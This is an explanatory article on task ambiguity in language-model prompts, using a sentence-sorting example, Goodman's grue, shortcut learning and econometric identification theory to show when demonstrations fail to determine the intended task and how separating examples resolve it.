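# When Examples and Instructions Do Not Determine the Task a User Intends

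## When one prompt fits several tasks

Task ambiguity arises when everything a user has given a language model fits more than one task. A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. Users specify a task by describing it in the prompt or giving examples. Suppose a user wants to sort sentences into two groups. The user labels "The duck is in the canyon" X and "The researcher is in the museum" Y, then adds "The bear is in the museum" and leaves its label for the model to fill in.

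The sentence about the bear gets an X if X marks an animal, but a Y if X marks an outdoor scene. Both rules fit the prompt because the only animal in the labelled sentences is also the only thing outdoors. A third rule, that a sentence gets an X only if it has both an animal and an outdoor scene, also fits and gives the bear sentence a Y.

| Sentence | X for an animal | X for an outdoor scene | X only for both |
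|---|---|---|---|
| The duck is in the canyon (user's label: X) | X | X | X |
| The researcher is in the museum (user's label: Y) | Y | Y | Y |
| The bear is in the museum | X | Y | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | Y | X | Y |

The last row contains a way out. If the user labels the hiker X, only the outdoor rule survives.

These sentences are slightly adapted from AmbiBench, a test set that Tamkin, Handa and colleagues introduced in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022). They are deliberately artificial, but the paper also includes a more practical example. An employee wants a model to write commands that create storage "buckets" on Amazon's cloud service, and supplies two examples. By chance, both are for people with Japanese names, and both commands place the bucket in Amazon's Japanese region. The next request is for Margaret Richards. The company may keep everything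 in Japan, or it may want each bucket near its owner. The employee may not have noticed that the examples fit both rules, and a wrong region is easy to overlook in a long command with many other settings.

### Demonstrations, instructions and in-context learning

Each worked example in these prompts is a demonstration, which pairs an input with the output the user wants. The other way to convey a task is an instruction, which describes in words what the model should do, such as "Output X if the sentence mentions an animal and Y otherwise". A prompt can contain demonstrations, instructions or both. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies prompts by how many demonstrations they contain. Zero-shot prompts have none, one-shot prompts have one and few-shot prompts have several.

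A task is a rule that assigns each input an output or a set of acceptable outputs. The intended task is the one the user has in mind, whether or not the prompt conveys it. A prompt is ambiguous when it permits outputs that the user would reject. A request for a short poem about rain has countless good answers, but it is not ambiguous if the user would be happy with any of them.

In-context learning is a model's adaptation to a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights, the numbers in the network that training sets. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes this adaptation as happening within a single forward pass, which is one run of the prompt through the network. In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 tasks and demonstrations purely as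 text, instead of training it further for each new task, as was usual. Some authors use the term only for learning from demonstrations, but *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that the original definition also included instructions. The broader sense is more useful for task ambiguity because a user can leave a task open with either demonstrations or instructions.

Users of current models still face this problem. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide to its Claude models, advises making examples varied enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. Researchers build such patterns deliberately. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses English verbs whose past tense looks the same as the present. A prompt that turns "cut" into "cut" and "put" into "put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". A verb like "walk" would distinguish the two tasks,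 because its past tense is "walked". *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) calls demonstrations "ambiguous" when several plausible rules explain them and "identifying" when they point more strongly to one.

### What task ambiguity is not

Several other difficulties produce the same symptom, a model that gives the wrong answer or wavers between two, and they call for different remedies.

In one kind of ambiguity, the task is clear but the input is not. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of deciding whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The sentence does not contain the answer. A similar problem would arise in the sorting example if the user had plainly asked for animals and then supplied "The bat is in the museum". More demonstrations of the task would not help there, because the missing information is about what is in the museum.

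Noisy or contradictory labels are close to the opposite of task ambiguity, in which too many rules fit the prompt. If the user labels the duck sentence X at the top of the prompt and Y further down, no rule fits. A single wrong label is harder to spot. If a user means "outdoors" but types Y for the hiker in the meadow, the prompt is still consistent. It fits the animal rule and the rule that requires both features, but excludes the rule the user had in mind. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) randomly replaced the labels in demonstrations to test how much models depend on correct ones. That question is separate from the ambiguity in the duck and researcher examples, whose labels are both correct.

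Some tasks are clearly specified but too hard for the model. An instruction to answer X for prime numbers and Y for all other whole numbers covers every case, so the user has nothing left to clarify. A model that must answer at once, without any tool for calculation, may still be guessing when the number has three hundred digits.

Low confidence can also have causes outside the prompt. If the instruction is to mark animals, "The pangolin is in the museum" has one right answer, but a model whose training text seldom mentioned pangolins might still put 55 percent on X and 45 percent on Y.

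Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, draw the line between ambiguity and a model's own uncertainty formally. Let $H$ be the set of all outputs that satisfy the requirements stated in the prompt, and let $H^*$ be the set of outputs the user would actually accept. The prompt is ambiguous when $H$ contains all of $H^*$ and something more:

$$H \supset H^*$$

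For a user who has animals in mind, the only acceptable label for the bear is X, so $H^*$ is {X}. The requirement is that the label follow some rule that fits the two demonstrations, and both labels do, so $H$ is {X, Y}. Neither set depends on the model. Model uncertainty is a separate quantity, which Kobalczyk and colleagues measure by how much the model's outputs vary. They note that outputs can vary widely even on an unambiguous problem, either because the problem is too hard for the model or because the model makes things up.

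The definition assumes that an output objectively either meets a requirement or doesn't, but many real prompts are less clear-cut. The assumption is reasonable when the requirement is that a program pass a given test. It is less reasonable for "keep the tone friendly", because two careful readers could disagree about which outputs belong in $H$.

Even so, it is right to separate how sure a model is of its answer from whether the evidence determines that answer, and the rest of the subject depends on this distinction. The model's confidence is a property of the model, while whether the evidence determines the answer depends on the evidence and the candidate class, which is the set of all tasks considered possible before the prompt is given.

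If the three rules in the table are the only candidates, the two labelled sentences rule out none of them, so all three belong to what statisticians call the identified set. The rules disagree about the bear, so its label is undetermined, even if a model gives X a probability of 0.99. That probability must depend partly on tendencies the model acquired in training. If most people who write such sentences are thinking of animals, a model that tends to assume this will usually be right. But a user who was thinking of the outdoors will get a wrong answer with the same confidence, and the two demonstrations contain nothing that could have prevented the error. In contrast, all three rules give "The hawk is in the marsh" an X, so its label is determined even though the task is not, and even if a model is uncertain about it.

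Whether a prompt determines the task depends as much on the candidate class as on the evidence. Someone who knows beforehand that only the setting matters, and that X stands for outdoors, has a class with one member and needs no demonstrations. Someone who also considers the rule "X for an animal or an outdoor scene" needs more demonstrations than the table suggests, because labelling the hiker X no longer singles out the outdoor rule. These two people could therefore disagree about whether the prompt determines the task even if they read every word of it the same way.

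### Older forms of the problem

Philosophers knew of this difficulty long before anyone wrote a prompt. In an example from Nelson Goodman's *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE day, the day the Second World War ended in Europe, and every marble is red. Everyone expects the hundredth to be red too. Goodman then calls a marble "S" if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are also S, but if the hundredth is S, it will not be red.

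Goodman's later and better-known version concerns emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two predicates give different predictions for emeralds not examined before *t*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that one can define infinitely many such predicates, all with incompatible predictions. We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that logical form could not separate good predicates from bad, and appealed to habit instead. People have used "green" in far more past predictions than "grue", which makes it better entrenched,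 and Goodman's rule is to prefer the hypothesis with the better entrenched predicate.

That answer rules out "grue" but doesn't help with the duck, because "animal" and "outdoors" are both old, ordinary words and neither is obviously better entrenched. In Goodman's scheme, two conflicting hypotheses are both "nonprojectible" if each has supporting cases, no counterexample and cases not yet examined, and neither overrides the other. Neither hypothesis then justifies a prediction.

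Philosophers still argue over how much of the riddle was new. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, holds that people had long recognised that past patterns can continue in many ways. On Norton's account, the new part was the claim that no theory of induction could ever choose between the continuations, and Norton rejects that claim. Task ambiguity depends only on the older, less controversial point that a finite list of cases fits many rules. Choosing one of those rules therefore requires something besides the list.

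The same problem arose in image classifiers, which are networks trained to name what a picture shows. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for a rule that works on pictures resembling the training set and fails on others. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Another network that appeared to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. This worked because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Reliance on backgrounds remains the best documented shortcut in natural images, according to *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026), and it is why classifiers for wildlife cameras lose much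 of their accuracy at new locations.

The toy example from Geirhos and colleagues is the closest parallel to the duck and the researcher. Their training pictures showed stars in the top right or bottom left corner and smaller moons in the top left or bottom right, so a network could sort them correctly by shape, location or number of white pixels. The network used location, whereas people use shape.

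The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by members of the same group, says that both solutions were valid for the training set, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer the human one. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) instead describes models as actively preferring shortcuts because they are simple. The two statements are compatible because the pictures did not favour location over shape, but the network's design did. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which looks for the same local features all over an image, could not have learned this shortcut from the same pictures.

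Giving instructions in words does not remove the problem. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) deals with robots that follow spoken or written commands. If each command in training tends to appear alongside some irrelevant visual cue, the robot can learn to act on the cue and ignore the words. Testers can check for this by pairing one command with the cue that usually accompanied another, much as the example of the bear in the museum pairs an animal with an indoor scene.

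Tamkin and colleagues count shortcut learning as one form of task ambiguity. Ambiguity in a prompt is in some ways worse, because the model may have only two sentences as evidence, while a classifier has thousands of pictures. It is also easier to fix, because the person who knows the intended task is usually still present. That person can resolve the ambiguity by labeling the hiker in the meadow, whereas more examples of ducks in canyons would not help.

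## Which tasks a prompt leaves possible

More examples of ducks in canyons would not help distinguish the animal rule from the outdoor rule, because the two rules agree on all of them. Economists had the same problem about a century ago. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces the textbook case to Philip Wright's 1915 discussion of pig iron, which appeared to have an upward-sloping demand curve, as if buyers wanted more of it at higher prices. Wright pointed out that this was actually the supply curve. Each observed price and quantity is a point where supply meets demand. If demand shifts while supply stays the same, the points trace out the supply curve, and collecting more of them would not reveal the demand curve.

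Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps. Researchers first infer the probability distribution that produced their observations, then infer the economic behaviour behind that distribution. A larger sample makes the first step more accurate but may not help with the second. Koopmans introduced the word "identifiability" to describe whether the second step is possible.

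### Equivalent tasks and the identified set

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) gave the general definitions a year later in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. A "structure" is a complete account of how the data arise, such as a supply curve together with a demand curve. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate exactly the same distribution of observed data, so no sample of any size can distinguish them. The data identify a feature of the true structure if the feature has the same value in every equivalent structure that the researcher considers possible. Data can therefore identify only some features of a structure, as when Wright's points identify the supply curve but not the demand curve.

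A task in a prompt corresponds to a structure, and the candidate class corresponds to the set of structures the researcher considers possible. Two tasks are observationally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. For example, the animal rule and the outdoor rule are observationally equivalent on the duck and researcher sentences.

Koopmans and Reiersol had probability distributions in mind, whereas a prompt may contain just two labels that the user picked by hand. The idea carries over, because Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, show that identification does not require a statistical model. It requires a set of possibilities, an account of what one would observe under each, and a quantity one wants to know. The observation identifies the quantity if every possibility that agrees with the observation gives the quantity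 the same value. For a prompt with demonstrations $D$ and a candidate class $\mathcal{C}$, the possibilities that agree with the observation are

$$I(D)=\{f\in\mathcal{C} : f(x_i)=y_i \text{ for every demonstration } (x_i,y_i) \text{ in } D\}.$$

The tasks that a prompt leaves possible form the identified set, which machine learning researchers call the version space. If the set contains exactly one task, the prompt point-identifies that task. A new input $x$ is a determined query if every task $f$ in the set gives the same $f(x)$, even when the set contains more than one task.

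Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses the term "partial identification" when data and assumptions exclude some values of a quantity but leave more than one. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, cites an early example from 1934 by the economist Ragnar Frisch. Frisch wanted the slope of the relationship between two quantities when both are measured with error. The data confined the slope to an interval, which he called the "possibility set", but gave no reason to prefer one slope in the interval to another.

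Even so, according to Manski, most researchers in the twentieth century treated identification as all or nothing. To get a single number, they adopted assumptions they found hard to defend. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, observe that people still tend to expect an identification strategy to produce an exact value.

### Sixteen rules and two labelled sentences

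The sorting example is small enough to work out completely. Suppose the label can depend only on whether the sentence mentions an animal and whether the scene is outdoors. There are then four types of sentence, and a rule gives each type an X or a Y, so the candidate class contains $2^4 = 16$ rules. Some are odd, such as the rule that gives every sentence an X, or the one that gives an X only to sentences with exactly one of the two features.

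The duck sentence requires an X for animals outdoors, and the researcher sentence requires a Y for indoor scenes without animals. Each of the other two types could still be labeled X or Y, which leaves $2^2 = 4$ rules: the animal rule, the outdoor rule, the rule that requires both features, and the rule that requires at least one.

| Sentence | Animal | Outdoor | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
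| The worm is in the meadow | X | X | X | X |
| The bear is in the museum | X | Y | Y | X |
| The hiker is in the meadow | Y | X | Y | X |
| The painter is in the library | Y | Y | Y | Y |

The prompt excludes twelve of the sixteen rules, so it only partially identifies the task. The worm and painter sentences are determined queries, and the bear and hiker sentences are not.

The worm is an easy case because its sentence is of the same type as the duck's, but a prompt's examples can also determine the answer to a query that resembles none of them. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) study when the examples in a prompt force an answer, not just when a model favours it. They give an exact test for tasks that consist of linear equations over a finite set of numbers.

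A lamp with three switches, A, B and C, illustrates the test. Only some of the switches are connected to the lamp, and it lights when an odd number of the connected ones are on. It lights with A and B on but stays dark with B and C on. Two wirings fit these observations: either only A is connected, or only B and C are. Nobody has tried A and C together, but the lamp must light, because exactly one of them is connected under either wiring. Turning on A alone would light the lamp under only the first wiring. In this kind of task, a prompt determines the answer to a query exactly when some combination of the demonstrated inputs adds up to the query. Adding "A and B" to "B and C" cancels B, which appears twice, and leaves "A and C".

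### More evidence of the same kind

Whether more demonstrations would help depends on where they come from. Suppose the user takes sentences from a book in which animals are always outdoors and people are always indoors. A thousand labelled sentences from that book would leave the same four rules possible as the first two sentences did, so the user has an identification problem.

If the user instead picks sentences at random from a mixture of all four types and happens to start with the duck and the researcher, the same four rules remain, but only because the sample is small. Bears in museums and hikers in meadows will eventually appear, and their labels will determine the rule. The two-sentence prompt is identical in both situations, so a model cannot tell from the prompt which one it is in.

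Manski's example of an identification problem is a survey that some people do not answer. A larger survey gets more answers but also more nonrespondents, and if nobody knows why people do not answer, the population average stays uncertain at any sample size. Reducing that uncertainty requires better data, perhaps from some of the people who did not respond the first time. The employee who wanted storage buckets on Amazon's cloud service could be in the same position. If everyone who has received a bucket so far has a Japanese name and works in Japan, the company's entire archive of past commands fits both rules.

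Econometricians usually define the identified set as the possibilities that would remain after unlimited evidence of a given kind. For a prompt, the term refers to the tasks that remain possible given the demonstrations the user supplied, so another demonstration can still shrink the set.

### Bounds on accuracy

Suppose a model follows the animal rule and the four types of sentence are equally common. If the user also means the animal rule, the model labels every sentence correctly. If the user means the outdoor rule, the model mislabels every animal indoors and every outdoor scene without an animal, and scores 50 percent. If the user requires both features, the model mislabels only the animals indoors and scores 75 percent. If the user accepts either feature, it mislabels only the outdoor scenes without animals and again scores 75 percent. The two labelled sentences fit all four rules,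 so they give no reason to expect one of these scores over another.

More generally, a model that commits to a rule $h$ from the identified set has an accuracy of at least

$$1-\max_{f\in I(D)} P\big(h(x)\neq f(x)\big),$$

where $P$ is the share of future inputs on which the two rules differ. Committing to one of the other three rules would give the same range, because each rule has an opposite in the set that disagrees with it on every undetermined sentence. The animal rule is the opposite of the outdoor rule, and "both" is the opposite of "either".

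In this example, the lower bound is the share of future sentences that are determined queries. If 90 percent of them describe animals outdoors or people indoors, the model will be right at least 90 percent of the time under any of the four rules, so the ambiguity is easy to miss. A user who checks ten sentences may find one error and attribute it to chance, even though the model gets every sentence about a bear in a museum wrong.

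Manski's approach to missing survey answers also gives bounds on the share of sentences that should get an X. With the four types equally common, half of all sentences belong to types that the user has labelled, and half of those get an X, which is 25 percent of the total. The labels for the other half are missing, so the overall share is 25 percent if none of them is an X and 75 percent if all of them are. These bounds cannot be tighter, because the "both" rule produces 25 percent and the "either" rule produces 75 percent.

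### Why no learner can be right for every user

A better learner would still have the problem with the bear sentence. Let $f$ and $g$ be two tasks that fit the prompt but give different outputs for a query $x$. Suppose one user intends $f$, another intends $g$, and both send this prompt with the query $x$. The learner's answer can depend only on the prompt, the query and what the learner acquired in training, all of which are the same for both users. Both users therefore get the same answer, which cannot equal both $f(x)$ and $g(x)$.

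Choosing at random does not avoid this. If the learner outputs $f(x)$ with probability $p$ and $g(x)$ with probability $q$, then $p+q\leq 1$, so at least one of the users gets the right answer with probability at most one half.

The proof does not depend on the learner's size, training or method of reasoning. But it concerns only the worst case, so a learner can still satisfy nearly everyone if most users mean the task it assumes. Information from outside the prompt, such as the user's earlier requests, can also help, but only by adding evidence that may remove $f$ or $g$ from the identified set.

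Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove a related result about the average error over a family of tasks. In their simplest example, a patient reports pain to a language model on a scale from one to ten. The true severity is a number between 0 and 1, and the right treatment depends on its exact value, but every patient whose severity is at least 0.3 and below 0.4 reports a four. If all severities are equally common, the model does best by aiming for the middle of that interval. The average squared error is then $0.1^2/12$, or about 0.0008, and data from more patients cannot reduce it.

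Their theorem concerns $K$ equally likely tasks that differ enough for no single set of predictions to serve two of them well. Let $\delta$ be the smallest average loss that one set of predictions must incur across any two of the tasks, $\alpha$ the probability that the user's task belongs to the family, and $B$ an upper limit on the information about the task that reaches the part of the system that produces the answer. The user's expected loss is then at least

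$$\alpha\,\delta\left[1-\frac{B+\log 2}{\log K}\right]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. For a prompt that conveys nothing about the task, $B$ is zero, and the bound is positive whenever the family has more than two tasks.

The sixteen sorting rules show how weak the bound can be. If all sixteen are equally likely, the labels of the duck and researcher sentences cut the possibilities to four, which supplies two bits of information. The bracket then equals $1-(2+1)/4$, or one quarter. Two rules that differ on only one of four equally common sentence types have a $\delta$ of a quarter of a bit, where one bit is the loss from giving the correct label a probability of one half. The theorem therefore guarantees an average loss of at least one sixteenth of a bit. The true minimum is half a bit, since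 even an ideal learner can do no better than give each label a probability of one half on half of the sentences.

Mguni and colleagues conclude that language is a channel of limited capacity and that prompting alone cannot make a model a universal problem solver. The pain scale does have this limit, but the user could supply the two bits missing from the sorting prompt with a few more words. In everyday use, the error is more likely to persist because users leave out information than because language could not express it.

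### When the ambiguity does no harm

Some tasks in the identified set may differ only in ways that never affect the user. This can happen in reward learning, where an algorithm uses human behaviour or preferences to infer a reward function, which gives numerical scores to an agent's actions and their results. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit such data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, so watching an expert who always takes it cannot reveal whether the rewards have been doubled. A system that only needs to find the best action can use either reward function.

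Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance and define it precisely. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the application needs to compute from it. The application tolerates the ambiguity in the data if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\implies g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

To apply the condition to a prompt, let $R$ be a task, $f$ the labels it gives to the demonstrated inputs, and $g$ the labels it gives to the inputs that the user will submit later. A user who will submit only animals outdoors and people indoors can ignore the differences between the four remaining rules. Those differences matter to a user who will submit a bear in a museum, so whether the ambiguity is tolerable depends on the inputs the user will submit as well as on the prompt.

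Whether the ambiguity matters also depends on what the user wants from the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that understanding an expert requires recovering the expert's true preferences, but imitating the expert does not. Similarly, a user may be happy with every label the model produces, but if they ask it to write down the rule for a colleague whose sentences are of other types, the rule may not work on those sentences.

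Ambiguity can matter even less in open-ended tasks, where one output may be right under several interpretations of the prompt. Suppose a user demonstrates a style of summary with examples that all have three sentences and fewer than sixty words. The user may care about the number of sentences or the number of words. These two tasks have different sets of acceptable outputs, but a three-sentence summary of fifty words is acceptable under both. The impossibility proof does not apply here because it assumes that no single output is right under both tasks.

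### The law of decreasing credibility

Where the ambiguity does matter, an assumption about the user can reduce it. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", from a book published in 2003, describes the cost: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Tamer recommends reporting a menu of results under different assumptions, so that readers can see how much each conclusion owes to them. For the duck and researcher sentences, with new sentences spread equally over the four types, a menu might look like this:

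| Assumption about the user's rule | Rules that fit | Accuracy of the animal rule on new sentences | Label for the bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: any sentence can have either label | Too many to list | 0% to 100% | Open |
| Only the animal and the setting matter | 4 | 50% to 100% | Open |
| Only one of those two features matters | 2 | 50% or 100% | Open |
| Only the animal matters | 1 | 100% | X |

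Assuming that only one feature matters removes half of the remaining rules but does not improve the worst case. Under that assumption, though, one more label, for either the bear or the hiker, would determine the task. The last assumption determines the task without any more labels, but a user who meant the outdoors would have good reason to reject it.

Some assumptions sound substantial but rule nothing out. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) gives an example, though it concerns the labels that language models report rather than what a user intends. Suppose several models have sorted a collection of texts into toxic and harmless, and a researcher wants to know what share of the texts is actually toxic. With no assumption about the models' accuracy, the share could be anything from 0 to 1, because the models' labels might be unrelated to the truth.

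The bounds remain 0 to 1 even if we add the seemingly reasonable assumption that toxic texts tend to attract at least as many "toxic" reports as harmless ones do. This assumption allows both kinds of text to attract equally many, in which case the reports could again be unrelated to the truth. Consulting more models does not solve the problem either, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

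An outside check on accuracy narrows the bounds. Suppose a separate test shows that the models flag at least 80 percent of toxic texts and clear at least 90 percent of harmless ones, and that they flag 40 percent of a new collection. At most half of the collection can be toxic, because if more were, the models would have flagged more than 40 percent. A similar calculation shows that at least a third must be toxic.

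Assumptions about users can be uninformative in the same way. Assuming that the user has a sensible rule in mind does not help with the bear sentence, because the animal rule and the outdoor rule are both sensible. Other assumptions are informative but risky. If users choose their examples carefully, anyone who meant animals would have included an animal indoors, so the absence of such an example counts against the animal rule. But the employee with the storage buckets may never have noticed that a second rule fitted. Skalse and Abate make the general point that inferring people's goals from their behaviour requires a model of how they act on those goals, and that any simple model will be wrong to some extent.

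Manski is also sceptical of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits, because he sees no serious basis for believing that simple hypotheses about the world are more likely to be true. Simplicity is easier to defend as a guide to what users want, since people make up these rules themselves and probably prefer simple ones. Even then, it would at most favour the two single-feature rules over "both" and "either", and would not decide between animals and the outdoors.

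Wide bounds can be frustrating. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. Manski's response to such complaints is that researchers should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. But a language model usually has to respond to the next input, and the bounds alone do not determine how it should respond.

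### Which candidates to admit

The identified set depends on the candidate class, so a critic could object that calling a prompt ambiguous describes only the rules someone chose to list.

Econometricians openly acknowledge this dependence on assumptions. Manski holds that all empirical conclusions come from data combined with assumptions, and Lewbel holds that even a purely experimental study needs assumptions to identify anything. Koopmans and Reiersol answer part of the objection by saying that researchers should base their assumptions on prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly on simplicity, but not on a wish to identify the quantity that interests them. In the sorting example, a researcher may not drop the outdoor rule from the list just because doing so would settle the bear's label.

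The choice of candidate tasks also affects claims of ambiguity much less than claims of certainty. Adding candidates can only enlarge the identified set, since every task that already fitted the prompt still fits it. Two tasks that a real user might mean and that give different answers to a query are therefore enough to show that the prompt leaves the answer open, whatever other candidates are added. Showing that a prompt determines an answer requires confidence that the list of candidates includes every plausible task.

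That confidence is hard to attain. Manski quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that many hypotheses nobody is able to imagine may account for the known facts as well as the ones people have thought of. The worm sentence shows how easily this can happen, even with a rule that is easy to imagine. Its label is determined among the sixteen rules, but a user who wanted an X for birds would also have labelled the duck X and the researcher Y, and would want a Y for the worm.

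A prompt sometimes shows that the list is too short. If the user labels the duck in the canyon X and "The goose is in the marsh" Y, none of the sixteen rules fits and the identified set is empty. Either one of the labels is a mistake or the rule depends on something else, perhaps the canyon. Koopmans and Reiersol showed more generally that data can test an assumption if the assumption rules out some patterns the data could otherwise have shown. A list that passes such a test may still be incomplete. For example, if every animal in the demonstrations were a bird, the bird rule could go unnoticed no matter how many demonstrations there were.

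Researchers who build artificial tests can decide in advance which rules count as possible tasks. Anyone interpreting an ordinary request has to work out the possible tasks from what people tend to ask for.

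## How many examples it takes, and which ones

A demonstration helps to decide between two tasks only if they give different outputs for its input. Such a demonstration is a separating example for those tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then leaves the city for the USA blank. Tokyo and Paris are each both the capital and the largest city of their country, so the answer could be Washington or New York. Adding Egypt and Cairo would not help, because Cairo is also both. Adding Australia and Sydney would show that the task is to name the largest city, because Australia's capital is Canberra.

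### The chance that random examples miss the difference

Suppose the user draws examples at random from some source, and two rules give different outputs for a share $d$ of the inputs in it. One example fails to separate the rules with probability $1-d$, so $n$ independent examples all fail with probability

$$(1-d)^n.$$

| Share of inputs on which the rules differ | Random examples | Chance that none separates them |
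|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 67% |
| 0.02 | 149 | 5% |
| 0 | Any number | 100% |

If the four types of sentence are equally common, the animal rule and the outdoor rule differ on half of all sentences, so five random sentences will probably separate them. In the book where animals are always outdoors and people always indoors, the two rules never differ, so $d$ is zero.

A small $d$ also limits how often the wrong rule causes errors. Suppose a model follows the wrong rule whenever the examples fail to separate it from the right one. If later inputs come from the same source as the examples, its expected error rate is $d(1-d)^n$. With twenty examples, this is at most about 1.8 percent for any $d$, because examples usually separate rules that differ often, and rules that differ rarely cause few errors. This bound doesn't apply when later inputs come from a different source,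 and a low error rate is little help to a user for whom errors on rare inputs are the most harmful.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* includes an experiment in which the share of examples that separate the candidate tasks is known exactly. The candidates are addition, subtraction and multiplication on a clock with seventeen numbers, and the correct task is addition. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The other examples come from 242 pairs of numbers for which all three results differ. The experiment also replaces 5 percent of the answers with wrong ones, so no single example is fully conclusive.

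When a quarter of the examples were separating ones, an ideal reasoner that began with equal weight on the three tasks gave the two wrong ones a combined weight of 0.50 after one example, 0.22 after four, and about one in a hundred million after 64. The formula gives nearly the same figure for four examples. The chance that all four are (0, 0) is $0.75^4$, or 32 percent, and in that case two thirds of the weight stays on the wrong tasks. Multiplying the two gives 0.21.

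Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned the same task more slowly. When a quarter of the examples were separating, their average error was 0.56 after four examples and 0.05 after 64. When every example was separating, the average error after 64 was 0.003.

### Sports and countries

Nobody can calculate $d$ for most tasks in ordinary language, but researchers can still compare examples that seem to identify a task with examples that do not. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* makes this comparison with prompts that pair countries with sports. In the "identifying" pool, each country is paired with a distinctive national or traditional sport. In the "ambiguous" pool, the sport has some connection with the country, but several rules could explain the pairing. Each pool has ten pairs. Each prompt contains two, four or eight pairs, and the model has to name the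 sport for a new country, drawn from the same test list in both conditions. The paper tests two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and reports accuracy averaged over five repetitions.

| Demonstrations | Smaller model, ambiguous | Smaller model, identifying | Larger model, ambiguous | Larger model, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
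| 8 | 16.4% | 55.9% | 20.2% | 60.2% |

On Qwen3-235B-A22B, the larger model, two demonstrations that identified the intended task gave twice the accuracy of eight ambiguous ones. Increasing the number of ambiguous demonstrations from two to eight did not clearly improve accuracy for either this model or the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A second task linked companies to people, such as their founders. Identifying demonstrations again did better, raising accuracy with eight demonstrations from 82 to 99 percent in the smaller model and from 65 to 85 percent in the larger one. The advantage grew with the number of demonstrations in the sports task, but in the people task it stayed at about 17 percentage points in the smaller model and shrank slightly in the larger one, although the paper reports that it generally grows.

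The two pools contain different pairs, so they may differ in more than their ambiguity. Perhaps the identifying pairs are also more familiar, or closer to the answers on the test list. The clock arithmetic does not have this weakness, and it supports the same conclusion.

### When examples add up to an answer

The formula $(1-d)^n$ applies to one pair of rules at a time. Examples can also settle a query together when none of them settles it alone, as with the lamp and its three switches. The test for this is whether some of the demonstrated inputs add up to the query, a condition that follows from high-school algebra.

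Write 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, so that an input is a row such as (1, 1, 0). Let $w_A$ be 1 if switch A is connected to the lamp and 0 if it is not, and likewise for B and C. The lamp's state is

$$w_A x_A + w_B x_B + w_C x_C,$$

where 1 + 1 counts as 0, because two connected switches cancel out. Each demonstration is then an equation in the three unknowns. Adding two equations gives another true equation, so if a query is the sum of some demonstrated inputs, its answer is the sum of their labels under every wiring that fits. The set of all such sums is the row space of the examples.

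Now suppose the query is not in the row space, and we add an equation that sets its answer to either 0 or 1. A system of equations like this has no solution only if some of the equations add up to 0 = 1, with every unknown cancelled. The demonstrations alone cannot produce this contradiction, because the true wiring satisfies them all, so the sum would have to include the new equation. The other inputs in the sum would then add up to the query, which is impossible because the query is not in the row space. So some wirings that fit the demonstrations give 0, and others give 1. A query is therefore determined exactly when it lies in the row space.

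In the earlier example, the row space contains the two demonstrated inputs (A and B, then B and C), their sum (A and C) and the setting with everything off. The user can predict the lamp for these four settings without knowing the wiring, but not for the other four, which have one or three switches on. Someone who only turns on two switches at a time will never work out the wiring, because sums of such settings always have an even number of switches on.

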